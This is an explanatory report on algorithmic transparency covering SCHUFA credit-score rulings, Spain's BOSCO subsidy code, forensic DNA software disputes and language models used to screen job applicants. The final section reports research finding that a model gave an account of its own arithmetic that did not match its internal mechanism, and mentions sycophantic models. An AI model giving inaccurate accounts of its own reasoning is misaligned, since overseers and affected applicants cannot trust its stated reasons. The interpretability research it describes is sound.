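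*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters that the claimants received from SCHUFA in 2023. Each letter listed the data on file and the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous twelve months. For each score, it also gave a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that this was not enough for the claimants, who wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the figures.

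The loan rule shows what was missing from these letters. Suppose the bank rates two applicants' history with it as "good" and their payment records as "poor". Both have missed one payment, but the one with eight years at the bank scores 45 and gets the loan, while the one with six years scores 35 and doesn't. Neither can tell from the ratings which side of the threshold they are on, or why, without knowing how the bank weighs a good history against a poor record.

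The Higher Regional Court in Dresden sided with the claimants in October 2025. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set its judgments aside (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25) and sent all four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reported the same day that the court had decided in favour of the data collectors. MobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) noted that SCHUFA did not have to give any more information for the time being, but that the court had made it easier for consumers to prove their case.

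The court's full reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA. The court rejected the company's general argument that explaining how it weighs data would give away a protected algorithm. If a company's choice to accept or reject a customer actually depended on the score, SCHUFA must set out its rating for every type of data and the relative importance of these ratings. It can't refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. Under this judgment and the CJEU's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet, SCHUFA would have to show a judge what it wants to protect in a particular case.

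SCHUFA won its appeals because the Dresden court had not properly established that the scores were decisive. The court must now examine this separately for each score that SCHUFA sent out. The claimants must also reword two parts of their requests that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague.

The explanation might not have to include exact numbers. The reasons, as Rijo reports them, concern types of data, each covering several facts about a person. SCHUFA might comply by saying that past defaults counted for about half of the result and recent credit applications for a fifth. That would be more than it disclosed in 2023 but much less than the list of points for its new score.

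### How a customer can prove that the score decided

Someone who wants this explanation first has to show that a company relied on the score. Customers rarely have evidence of that because a bank's internal rules are as secret as SCHUFA's weights. German appeal courts had often dismissed claims for this reason, and the Federal Court of Justice named six that had asked too much of consumers.

It allowed judges to presume that a SCHUFA score was the reason for a rejection if the company turned the customer down shortly after receiving the score. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" and says that it shifts the burden of proof, so the customer no longer has to produce the bank's internal memos. SCHUFA could probably still rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the bank had found the applicant's income too low. The presumption should be most useful where an online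 shop refuses a purchase on account within seconds, and weaker where a bank employee spends two weeks on a mortgage application.

The presumption doesn't apply to the base score, the percentage that SCHUFA used to give people who asked about themselves. The court doubted whether the right to an explanation covers this score. That doubt follows from the logic of the 2023 ruling, because SCHUFA calculated the base score only for consumers, and lenders couldn't draw strongly on a score they never received. This is awkward for consumers, because the base score was the one they were most likely to know and ask about.

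### A right that begins with a refusal

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but says the rest of the ruling sets a disastrous course. As she reads it, people can look into the calculation only once they have suffered a concrete disadvantage, such as losing a loan or a flat. She argues that the court has turned a right that should give people control over their data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. She also argues that the judgments will still matter after SCHUFA has replaced the scores in question, because the court has defined the relationship between citizens and scoring systems in general.

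The text of the GDPR partly supports the court's position, because it ties the right to meaningful information to automated decisions. If nobody has used a score to decide anything, such a decision is hard to identify. However, the GDPR requires companies to give this information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a wider duty. The condition may also be slightly broader than Hubrig suggests. Nicolas describes the test as whether a company made its decision about the contract depend decisively on the score, and a customer who got a loan at a higher interest rate might meet it without being refused. That customer would probably find it harder to benefit from the presumption, which starts from a rejected contract.

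If people can demand an explanation only after a refusal, someone who suspects an error in their file must first apply for a loan and be turned down, and the application itself might lower their next score. With the new score, they can add up the points themselves and ask SCHUFA to correct a wrong date before applying anywhere. SCHUFA discloses more than the court would require, but only for the one score it chose to publish.

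Since 20 November 2026, a new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, has applied alongside the GDPR. The GDPR allows automated decisions without the person's consent if a national law permits them and protects the people concerned. In its 2023 ruling, the CJEU doubted that the existing German provision did so, which made a new one necessary. Schaaf reported that SCHUFA must now disclose the factors that most influence its score. People can't recalculate the score from these factors, but they may learn what to check first. If they can demand this disclosure without a prior refusal, the provision answers at least part of Hubrig's criticism.

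The legislators also dealt with what data a score may use. In a February 2026 comment on the draft, the industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of legal certainty but objected to a ban without exceptions on using address data. The older German provision had prohibited only scores that relied on address data alone. A strict ban would stop a bureau from marking somebody down for living in a poor neighbourhood. Disclosure could not achieve this, since a customer who learns that their neighbourhood counted against them still has the lower score. It is less clear whether "address data" would include how long someone has lived at an address, for which SCHUFA's new score awards up to 94 points.

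### Code: the program behind Spain's electricity subsidy

The system in the Spanish case had no secret weights. The *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for households that the law classes as vulnerable, and a 2017 royal decree sets out who qualifies. The Tribunal Supremo's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), describes discounts of 35 percent for vulnerable consumers and 50 percent for severely vulnerable ones. Most applicants must have an income below a limit that depends on household size and rises in special circumstances, such as disability. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income.

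A household applies to its electricity supplier, which enters the details into BOSCO, a program run by the energy ministry. BOSCO checks government databases and returns a green or red flag. The supplier must follow the result, which comes without reasons.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the ministry in September 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code. Civio received one document describing what the program does and how, and another listing typical applicant situations and the result the program should return for each.

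A judge who heard Civio's first lawsuit thought that the specification and the list of test cases were enough to show how the system works. But a specification describes the intended program, and the code may differ from it, just as the bank's programmer might type "more than 40" instead of "40 or more". The test cases, like the outsider's queries to the bank, cover only some of the possible inputs.

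Civio told the court that BOSCO had refused the subsidy to widows who should have received it. It had also found that the program required large families to give a form of consent that the law did not require. Civio wanted the code so that it could check for more errors like these.

It was also unclear what happened to applicants whom BOSCO could not assess because the databases lacked information. The judge in the first lawsuit said that these people were not refused, since the supplier would ask them for documents and decide on that basis. But the ministerial order that the Supreme Court quotes requires suppliers to reject these applications and pass on the program's reason.

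#### The government's objections

The government argued first that nobody needs the code to challenge a refusal. The eligibility rules are public law, so a rejected applicant can show that they meet them without proving that the program made a mistake. This is a fair point about a single, well-informed applicant, but it is less convincing for people who see a red flag, assume that the ministry knows the rules better than they do, and give up. If an error affects every widow in the same position, one person who reads the code can find it for all of them.

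Its second objection was copyright. Civio replied that Spanish law exempts laws and official decisions from copyright, and that BOSCO amounts to the law translated into a programming language. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls intellectual property an excuse for hiding how programs decide on people's rights. The Supreme Court agreed with the government that BOSCO is a tool and not a regulation, and that copyright protects its code. Civio conceded the point at the hearing. But the court held that copyright does not automatically justify secrecy, and that officials must weigh it against the public interest in access. It found that the risk of someone using the state's program without permission is not enough alone to exclude access.

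The third objection, security, was more serious. BOSCO is connected to databases with details of people's income, disabilities and experience of domestic violence. Government experts warned that attackers could study the code for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are undiscovered flaws that therefore have no fix. The attackers might then read or alter personal data, perhaps without the ministry noticing. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre also reported that disclosing source code makes a program's vulnerabilities more severe. These arguments had persuaded both lower courts.

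The Tribunal Supremo acknowledged the danger but said that the state can usually foresee such risks and so design its programs to withstand them. This reasoning is close to Kerckhoffs's principle for ciphers. It suits new software better than a program from 2017 whose developers may have counted on secrecy. Disclosing such a program could create a real risk until somebody has checked and repaired it.

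As a fallback that would reduce this risk, Civio had asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision, so it could check whether the conditions in the program match those in the law. An attacker would probably learn little from a line that compares a household's income with a published limit. The government replied that its objections applied to the whole program and that Civio had not shown which parts would be safe to release.

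#### What the Supreme Court decided

On 11 September 2025, almost seven years after Civio's request, the Supreme Court granted Civio access to the source code. The judges based the ruling on a principle of "algorithmic transparency", which they derived from the constitutional right of access to public records. Public authorities that automate decisions must let citizens see the basic features of the algorithm, and sometimes the code, to the extent that the case requires. The court considered it important in this case that BOSCO decides on the social rights of people in need and answers yes or no without giving reasons.

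Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, regards the ruling as a turning point. Ayuntamiento de Madrid (2025), in a report on access to public source code, treats it as especially relevant to a question that had divided legal opinion. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* presents it as a precedent for other government programs. It is unclear how much of BOSCO's code the ministry has since handed over, or whether anyone has checked the program suppliers now use against the law. The ruling gives Civio access to the code, which is not quite the same as publishing it for everyone.

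### What a refused applicant could check

The three kinds of disclosure help with different faults. Each fault in the table could cost an applicant a loan at the imaginary bank.

| What went wrong | With an explanation of the principles | With the weights | With the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk recorded a missed payment by mistake | The applicant learns that the bank counted a missed payment and can dispute it | The applicant also learns that it cost 15 points | The code contains no customer records, so the mistake doesn't appear in it |
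| The bank penalises missed payments too heavily | The applicant learns only that missed payments count against them | The applicant can object that one missed payment cancels out three years | The same, if the code includes the weights |
| The program requires more than 40 points instead of at least 40 | The applicant finds out only if the bank has noticed and describes what the program really does | An applicant with exactly 40 points can spot the error, if the bank also discloses the threshold | Anyone who can read the code can find the error before it affects anybody |

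The most useful form of disclosure therefore depends on the error, and it is not always the code. Glenn Rodríguez, who found a wrong answer on his COMPAS questionnaire, would have gained more from a list of the data used and their weights than from the program. A Spanish widow might instead have had correct records but faced a program that misapplied the law. She could have asked for an explanation under the GDPR, because Spain's data protection agency decided in 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. But an official who believed that the program followed the specification would have unknowingly given her the wrong explanation.

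The rights also belong to different people. Under the GDPR, CK could ask about the credit check on her, but a foundation could not have asked on behalf of everyone Dun & Bradstreet had scored. Under Spanish transparency law, anyone can request public information without giving a reason, so Civio did not need to find a rejected applicant first. But that law applies to public bodies, so it would not have helped OpenSCHUFA, which had to collect reports from thousands of volunteers because SCHUFA is a private company.

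Comparing rival systems would take more disclosure than any of the three rulings guarantees. Two credit bureaus may both tell a customer that defaults mattered most, yet give scores different enough to decide a loan, and the customer can't tell why. With both sets of weights, the customer could calculate what caused the difference. The German ruling comes closest to guaranteeing this, but a general statement about types of data would not be enough for the calculation.

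Even with all the weights and code, an outsider could judge BOSCO more completely than a credit score. BOSCO is correct if it applies the law correctly, and the law is public, so a careful reader can compare the code with it. No such text exists for a credit score, so an outsider could judge its weights only against repayment records, which none of these rulings would make available.

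## DNA analysis software: published methods, secret code and conflicting results

Civio wanted BOSCO's code because a program may not work as described. Defendants in American criminal courts have made the same argument about software that analyses DNA. The makers of the two leading programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, have described their methods in scientific journals but do not publish the code. The programs sometimes give different results for the same evidence, and reviewers have found errors in the code of similar software.

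### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories tell people apart by measuring short stretches of DNA at about twenty places on the chromosomes. At each place, or locus, a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. Analysts number the alleles by length. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and produces a chart with a peak for each allele it detects. A clean stain from one person produces one or two peaks per locus, which an analyst can compare directly with a suspect's alleles.

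A swab from a gun may hold a few cells from each of several people, and then the peaks overlap. An allele may fail to show up ("drop-out"), stray DNA may add a peak ("drop-in"), and the copying process leaves small false peaks next to real ones ("stutter"). Often nobody can say for certain which alleles belong to the same person. The software therefore reports a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the chart:

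likelihood ratio = probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of these peaks if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 supports the claim that he did not.

Suppose a mixture from two people shows alleles 11, 12, 14 and 15 at one locus, and each makes up a tenth of the alleles at that locus in the population. The suspect has 12 and 15. If he contributed, the other person must have 11 and 14, as 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2 percent of people do. If he did not, two unknown people have the four alleles between them. There are six ways to divide the alleles between a first and a second person, each with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, for a total of 0.0024. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.0024, or about 8. Ratios from separate loci multiply, so ten loci like this one would give a combined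 ratio of more than a billion.

A ratio of 8 multiplies the odds that the suspect contributed by eight. It doesn't mean that he is eight times as likely to have contributed as not. If the other evidence leaves him among a thousand equally plausible people, the odds that he contributed rise only from 1:999 to 8:999.

### How choices enter the number

This calculation ignored the heights of the peaks. Suppose 12 and 15 have tall peaks and 11 and 14 have short ones, which suggests that one person left more DNA and has both 12 and 15. A program that uses heights may rule out four of the six ways to divide the alleles. The bottom figure then falls to 0.0008 and the ratio rises to 25. For a suspect with 12 and 14, a program that ignores heights still gives 8, which counts against him, but one that uses them gives almost zero, which would clear him. TrueAllele and STRmix both use peak heights, but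 they model them differently.

Faint samples add the problem of drop-out. Suppose a stain from one person shows only a 12, while the suspect has 12 and 15. If each allele has a chance d of not showing up, then

likelihood ratio = d(1 − d) ÷ [0.01 × (1 − d²) + 0.18 × d(1 − d)]

The numerator is the chance that the suspect's 15 dropped out and his 12 did not. The denominator covers the 1 percent of people who have two copies of 12 and the 18 percent who have one. If d is 0.5, the ratio is about 5. If d is 0.001, it is about 1/10, so the same peak counts in the suspect's favour. Nobody can observe d directly, so a program has to estimate it from a model and from the laboratory's test data.

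The laboratory also usually sets an analytical threshold, the height below which the software ignores a peak, and an analyst often decides how many people contributed to the sample. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) repeat a textbook example in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the example, one set of peaks from two loci gives a likelihood ratio of 4,143 if the analyst assumes that the victim's DNA is in the mixture and 2,895 without that assumption. The ratio is 1,144 after a correction for shared ancestry in the population, and 8 if the alternative contributor might be the suspect's brother. They conclude that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for any sample.

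### What the makers publish and what they withhold

TrueAllele comes from Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that Mark Perlin co-founded, and STRmix comes from ESR, a research institute in New Zealand. Both programs use random simulation to test many possible allele combinations and mixture proportions, giving more weight to those that explain the peaks well. Two runs on the same data can therefore give slightly different ratios.

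The makers have also published tests. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) reports 111 comparisons from 72 criminal cases. For STRmix, the review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* cites a study in which 31 laboratories ran the software on 2,825 mixtures. An outsider can therefore learn the general method and something of the track record. But the companies withhold the implementation, including many small decisions about how to treat the data that a journal article may leave out.

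Unlike those in the Public Safety Assessment, these calculations are far too long to redo by hand, so an expert who wants to check a result needs at least a working copy of the program. Cybergenetics lets defence experts test TrueAllele online, but its terms for seeing the code are much stricter. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes the agreement the company offered one defendant. The defence expert could read the code only at a time and place of the company's choosing, under supervision and on camera. The expert could take only handwritten notes, had to give them to the company afterwards, and would automatically owe $1,000,000 for a breach.

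The expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, objected that under these terms he could not run the code or email colleagues about it. Cybergenetics later dropped the demand for his notes but kept most of the other conditions. Adams had already reviewed the STRmix code in 2015, and an Illinois court had ordered STRmix's makers to open it under a protective order. The New Jersey defence offered that protective order as a template.

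### One drug package, two results

In a California drug case, a defendant asked for DNA tests on two packages. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) give the results for one of them, which held a mixture of DNA from two people, in a commentary on an article about the case. TrueAllele's likelihood ratio was 1 over 1.2 million and STRmix's was 1 over 24. Both favoured the defendant, but by very different amounts. On a verbal scale that the US Justice Department adopted in 2018, a ratio of 24 counts as "limited support" and anything over a million as "very strong support". The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge, and the case ended in a plea agreement.

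William Thompson, a scholar of law and psychology, wrote the article. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves uninterpretable DNA in mother and daughter double homicide* describes him as the prosecutor's expert. In 2023, Thompson examined the two analyses locus by locus and traced the gap to differences in the thresholds, in the estimates of how much DNA each person had left, and in the probabilities the programs gave to the defendant's alleles. He also criticised TrueAllele's lower limit on some ratios as ad hoc. In his view, courts need to know the limits within which each program is valid, and laboratories may be working near or beyond those limits with samples like this one.

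Perlin and his co-authors reply that the lower limit came from a validation study and that the amount of data accounts for the gap. TrueAllele has no threshold and used 210 peaks. STRmix, with a threshold of 40 units, used 24. They reran STRmix on the same sample with other thresholds:

| Threshold | Peaks used | STRmix likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 1 over 3.35 |
| 40 (the reported result) | 24 | 1 over 24 |
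| 20 | 38 | 1 over 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 1 over 4.8 million |

At the lowest threshold shown, STRmix came close to TrueAllele's figure, which is good evidence that the threshold caused most of the gap. Finding this out required the program and the data file, but not the code. Their summary that more data yielded more information doesn't quite fit their numbers, since 54 peaks gave a weaker result than 38. The rerun also supports Thompson's broader point, because one laboratory setting changed the answer by a factor of about nine million.

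Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024) replied for the STRmix side in their own *Commentary On* the article. STRmix's developers also blame the different inputs, but they oppose Thompson's proposal that analysts try several thresholds on a real case. They consider this potentially dangerous because the analyst would have to choose among the results. They think a laboratory should instead set its threshold in advance, at the height below which peaks are no longer reliable. Thompson also wanted separate results for two and three contributors, whereas they would have the software average over the uncertainty about the number of contributors.

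Cybergenetics says that "both programs were right, based on different methods and data". That is possible because no true ratio exists, but it doesn't help a court decide whether the evidence for the defendant is limited or very strong. Nobody knows for certain whose DNA was on the package, so we can't tell from this case which program handled the sample better.

The programs had already given conflicting results in a murder case, *People v. Hillary*. New York prosecutors accused Oral Hillary of killing a twelve-year-old boy in 2011. TrueAllele's analysis of the DNA from under the boy's fingernails was inconclusive, while STRmix's supported the claim that Hillary had contributed to it. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that produced the DNA data had not validated the program for its own work. The judge later acquitted Hillary.

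Mixtures of known origin allow a better comparison. Butler and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Susan Greenspoon and others, who ran TrueAllele and STRmix on 48 mixtures they had prepared. In 79 of 152 comparisons, the two programs' likelihood ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other. In 40, they differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. Most of these 40 differences would not have changed the conclusion about a person, but 14 might have. For one four-person mixture, TrueAllele gave a ratio of less than one in ten million and STRmix gave one of more than a million. The researchers traced this conflict to differences in how the programs treat missing alleles and stutter.

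### What code reviews found

New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of prosecutions. The city resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge ordered it to. Adams then found a function that removed some loci from the calculation. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, the program dropped data when certain allele frequencies added up to more than 0.97. It did not notify the user, and neither the publications about FST nor its validation documents mentioned the step. The city later announced that it would phase out FST.

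Because the ratios from separate loci are multiplied together, removing a locus is the same as setting its ratio to 1. Removing a locus with a ratio of 1/10 makes the overall ratio ten times as large, which is worse for the defendant, while removing one with a ratio of 5 cuts the overall ratio to a fifth. The New Jersey court wrote that the function made FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt, but in a single case it could push the result either way. An expert who recalculated the ratio from the published method would have got a different answer from FST's without knowing why.

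The evidence about STRmix is more disputed. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error, present since 2012, had affected sixty criminal cases. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey court that 24 of these needed new likelihood ratios. The court wrote that the program had "produced false results in sixty cases", but a newspaper report it cited for this said the ratios in the new and original statements appeared to be the same. If so, the error changed little or nothing that a jury would have heard.

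The court is also inconsistent about how the errors were found. It first says that independent analysts found them by reviewing the code, but later concedes that testing had detected them first. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) published a correction saying that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. In a later murder case, *State v. Caneiro*, prosecutors for the State of New Jersey accused Heimdahl of "misciting a newspaper article" to suggest that code review had exposed catastrophic errors. The prosecutors were defending STRmix evidence, but the footnotes in the earlier ruling partly support their accusation. However, Adams said that his review had identified problems that "could not have been learned from any other source".

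Open code doesn't prevent such errors either. EuroForMix, a rival to STRmix, has code that anyone can read. Butler and colleagues report that in 2021 researchers ran both programs on the same 129 mixtures. When the researchers looked into the cases where the results diverged, they found a mistake in how EuroForMix handled stutter.

### State v. Pickett

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara nearby and found two handguns and a ski mask along their escape routes. Conventional analysis showed that Pickett was the main source of the DNA in two samples from the mask. The samples from the guns were not good enough for this method, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's software, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to one of the guns and to the mask, and did not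 link Ferrara to any of the items.

New Jersey courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, and the trial judge had to decide whether scientists in the relevant fields generally considered it reliable. Pickett's lawyers asked for the code before they cross-examined Perlin. The judge refused, but the Appellate Division reversed this decision in February 2021.

The appeal judges held that a defendant who shows a particular need may see the code of new software of this kind under a protective order, together with records of its testing, bugs and changes. The trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's intellectual property, and anything else particular to the case. The appeal judges found that Pickett had met this standard because computer science was one of the relevant fields and nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked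 whether the code carried out the published method correctly.

The state had cited 36 validation studies. The judges noted that seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and that Perlin had written six of these and advised on the seventh. Eighteen other courts had refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code, but the Appellate Division thought many of them had simply relied on an early Pennsylvania decision. It called the resulting body of authority a "house of cards".

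According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), prosecutors asked the court within two weeks to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. They also took the matter to the state's Supreme Court. In 2023 that court replaced the test of general acceptance in criminal cases with one based more directly on whether a method is reliable. The change should make evidence about errors, from tests or code, more important.

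### Should experts test the program or read its code?

Perlin argues that reading the code is impractical and adds little. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code, and at ten lines an hour a reader would need about eight and a half years. A laboratory can instead run the program on mixtures whose contributors it knows and see whether it gives high ratios to them and low ratios to everyone else. This tests the model, the code and the laboratory's settings together. The guidelines that American DNA laboratories follow also call for testing, not code review.

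The errors in STRmix and EuroForMix support this argument, since testing or comparison exposed both. FST counts against it, because FST had passed its validation studies and the hidden function still stayed in use until someone read the code. Some evidence suggests that the city added the function after a validation study, in which case that study could not have found it. The advocacy group Upturn raised the same concern in *Pickett*, where the version of TrueAllele that Cybergenetics had used was newer than every validation study the state cited.

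Tests also cover only some of the possible mixtures. Heimdahl and Matthews warned that correct results on the test samples don't rule out errors on others. Butler and colleagues likewise caution against assuming that a generally reliable method is reliable in a particular case. An assessor needs results for known samples as complex as the one in court.

It is also hard to confirm the size of a likelihood ratio, because there is no known correct value to compare it with. A laboratory can still check whether people who did not contribute to a sample get high ratios too often. If a program's ratios are sound, a non-contributor should get a ratio of x or more in at most one test in x. Any result with such a ratio is at least x times as probable for a contributor, and the probabilities for a contributor can't add up to more than 1. In one of the largest public datasets, three laboratories each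 ran STRmix on 56,857 comparisons with non-contributors. At most about 57 of these should produce a ratio above 1,000, which a laboratory can check. Fewer than one should exceed 100,000, so a laboratory can't use these data to tell whether a reported ratio of a billion should have been a million.

When the three laboratories in the same study gave STRmix identical input files, more than 92 percent of the ratios were within a factor of ten of one another, which is an encouraging sign of stability. Differences in the inputs matter much more. In another study described by Butler and colleagues, researchers processed 30 samples both on a rapid DNA machine and in the usual way, and the ratios for nine of them appeared to differ by a factor of at least ten billion.

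Reading the code would not have settled the dispute over the California drug package. Both programs may have worked as intended, and their makers disagree about how to treat faint peaks. Code review is better suited to finding undisclosed steps, as in FST. It need not take eight years, because an expert can run the code and concentrate on suspicious parts, if the terms of access allow this.

Good tests give outsiders grounds for trust only if outsiders can see the results. Butler and colleagues originally set out to assess the reliability of DNA mixture analysis, for which they consider this type of software the best available tool. But they found that the public validation data were not detailed enough for an independent assessment. Several laboratories invited them to examine their data privately. They declined, arguing that the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.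 They recommend that laboratories publish validation data in a standard format, which would let outsiders check a good deal without access to the code.

### A proposed federal rule

American federal courts have considered a proposed Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. When a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the rule would require that evidence to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. It would exempt basic scientific instruments, and its text doesn't mention access to code. The rule would not have applied to a case like *Pickett* even in federal court, because Perlin testified about TrueAllele's results. It would matter more if a prosecutor tried to submit a program's output without anyone to explain it.

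The proposal has stalled. It drew more than 70 written comments and was the subject of two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, objected that the rule was too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June the body that oversees the committee sent it back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether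 the rule is needed at all.

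## Language models: known parameters, unknown mechanism

The makers of TrueAllele and STRmix keep their code secret but can explain how the programs work. The developers of a large language model mostly can't explain how it works, even when they publish all its parameters. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Employers use these models to screen job applicants. A hospital with 300 applicants for a nursing post, for example, could show the model the job description and one résumé at a time, ask for a score from 0 to 100, and interview the twenty highest scorers.

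The hospital can choose between two kinds of model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, usually called weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion weights, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) runs it on a laptop. The weights of a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stay with the provider, and customers send in text and get text back. Many firms also rent out open-weight models over the internet. Their customers could download the weights but can't see whether the firm is using those weights.

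### How the weights produce a score

The program first cuts the résumé into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These numbers then pass through many layers of simple units. A unit works much like the imaginary bank's loan rule. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results. In the simplest design, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Other layers, called attention layers, move information between positions in the text, so that the "no" in "no nursing licence" can affect how the model processes "licence".

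The last layer gives a number to every token that could come next, and the program converts these numbers into probabilities. Suppose the model has to answer yes or no, and "yes" gets 2.1 and "no" gets 1.9. The probability of "yes" is e^2.1 ÷ (e^2.1 + e^1.9), or 55 percent. The program either draws a token at random with these probabilities or always takes the most likely one. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

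Anyone with an open-weight model and its code could, in principle, calculate its output by hand. Weights Press' *The Chinese Room* prints the weights of GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, in 80 volumes with instructions for the calculation. Each page holds 2,000 numbers, and the reader needs at least 2,000 sheets of blank paper and several months. Qwen 3.8 27B would need 13.5 million such pages, and calculating a single token at one multiplication per second would take more than 850 years. The reader would then have the same answer as the computer but still not know why the model produced it.

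Recalculating a Public Safety Assessment score shows how each of the nine factors contributed to it, and each factor has a predefined meaning. The units of a neural network don't, because a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and nobody chooses what any unit should stand for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

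Labelling the units afterwards is difficult because most of them respond to several unrelated ideas. One likely reason is that a model represents more ideas than it has units. Suppose two units store three ideas: nursing as (1, 0), law as (0, 1) and accounting as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both nursing and accounting, so neither label fits it. The pair (0.7, 0.7) could also mean a weaker mixture of nursing and law. A real model has a similar problem across a vast number of units.

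Publishing a model's weights therefore ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model understandable. With a hosted model, outsiders don't have the weights, and even the provider can't explain in general how they produce a score.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability research tries to work out a model's mechanism by examining its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a hosted model made by Anthropic, where they worked. They trained a substitute that approximately reproduces the model's internal activity with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea. For a given question, they could then graph which features had influenced which others in producing the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by suppressing features in the original model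 and seeing whether the answer changed as predicted.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that a model adds 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One set of features estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses only the last digits and in effect stores the fact that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign of it in the graph. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. If so, its explanations of other decisions may be equally unreliable. When a screening model rejects a nurse and cites "limited ward experience", it may be repeating a reason recruiters often give, regardless of what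 lowered the score.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the publication year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who had found the feature by studying sums might not have guessed that the model also uses it to predict publication years.

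A medical example more closely resembles judging applicants. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. It had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A researcher could test a résumé screener the same way, by suppressing features that represent an applicant's sex and checking whether the score changes.

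However, the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the cases they present are the successes. Even in those, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The substitute doesn't match the original exactly, and it copies the behaviour of the attention layers without explaining it. So the hospital could not count on an explanation for any particular applicant among its 300.

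### Can one model read another's weights?

In November 2026, according to Willison, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab gave the raw weights of neural networks to language models, in particular GPT-6 Astra, and found that these could both interpret and change them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that, from the weights alone, a model could name the game that a small network had learned to play, or the language that a tiny language model had been trained on. A model also raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent by changing 131,072 of its 800 million weights.

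But it could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter its users, until it inspected their attention patterns as they ran. An employer's questions about a screener are more like detecting sycophancy than naming a game, because a tendency to mark down career breaks, for example, is also spread through a large network.

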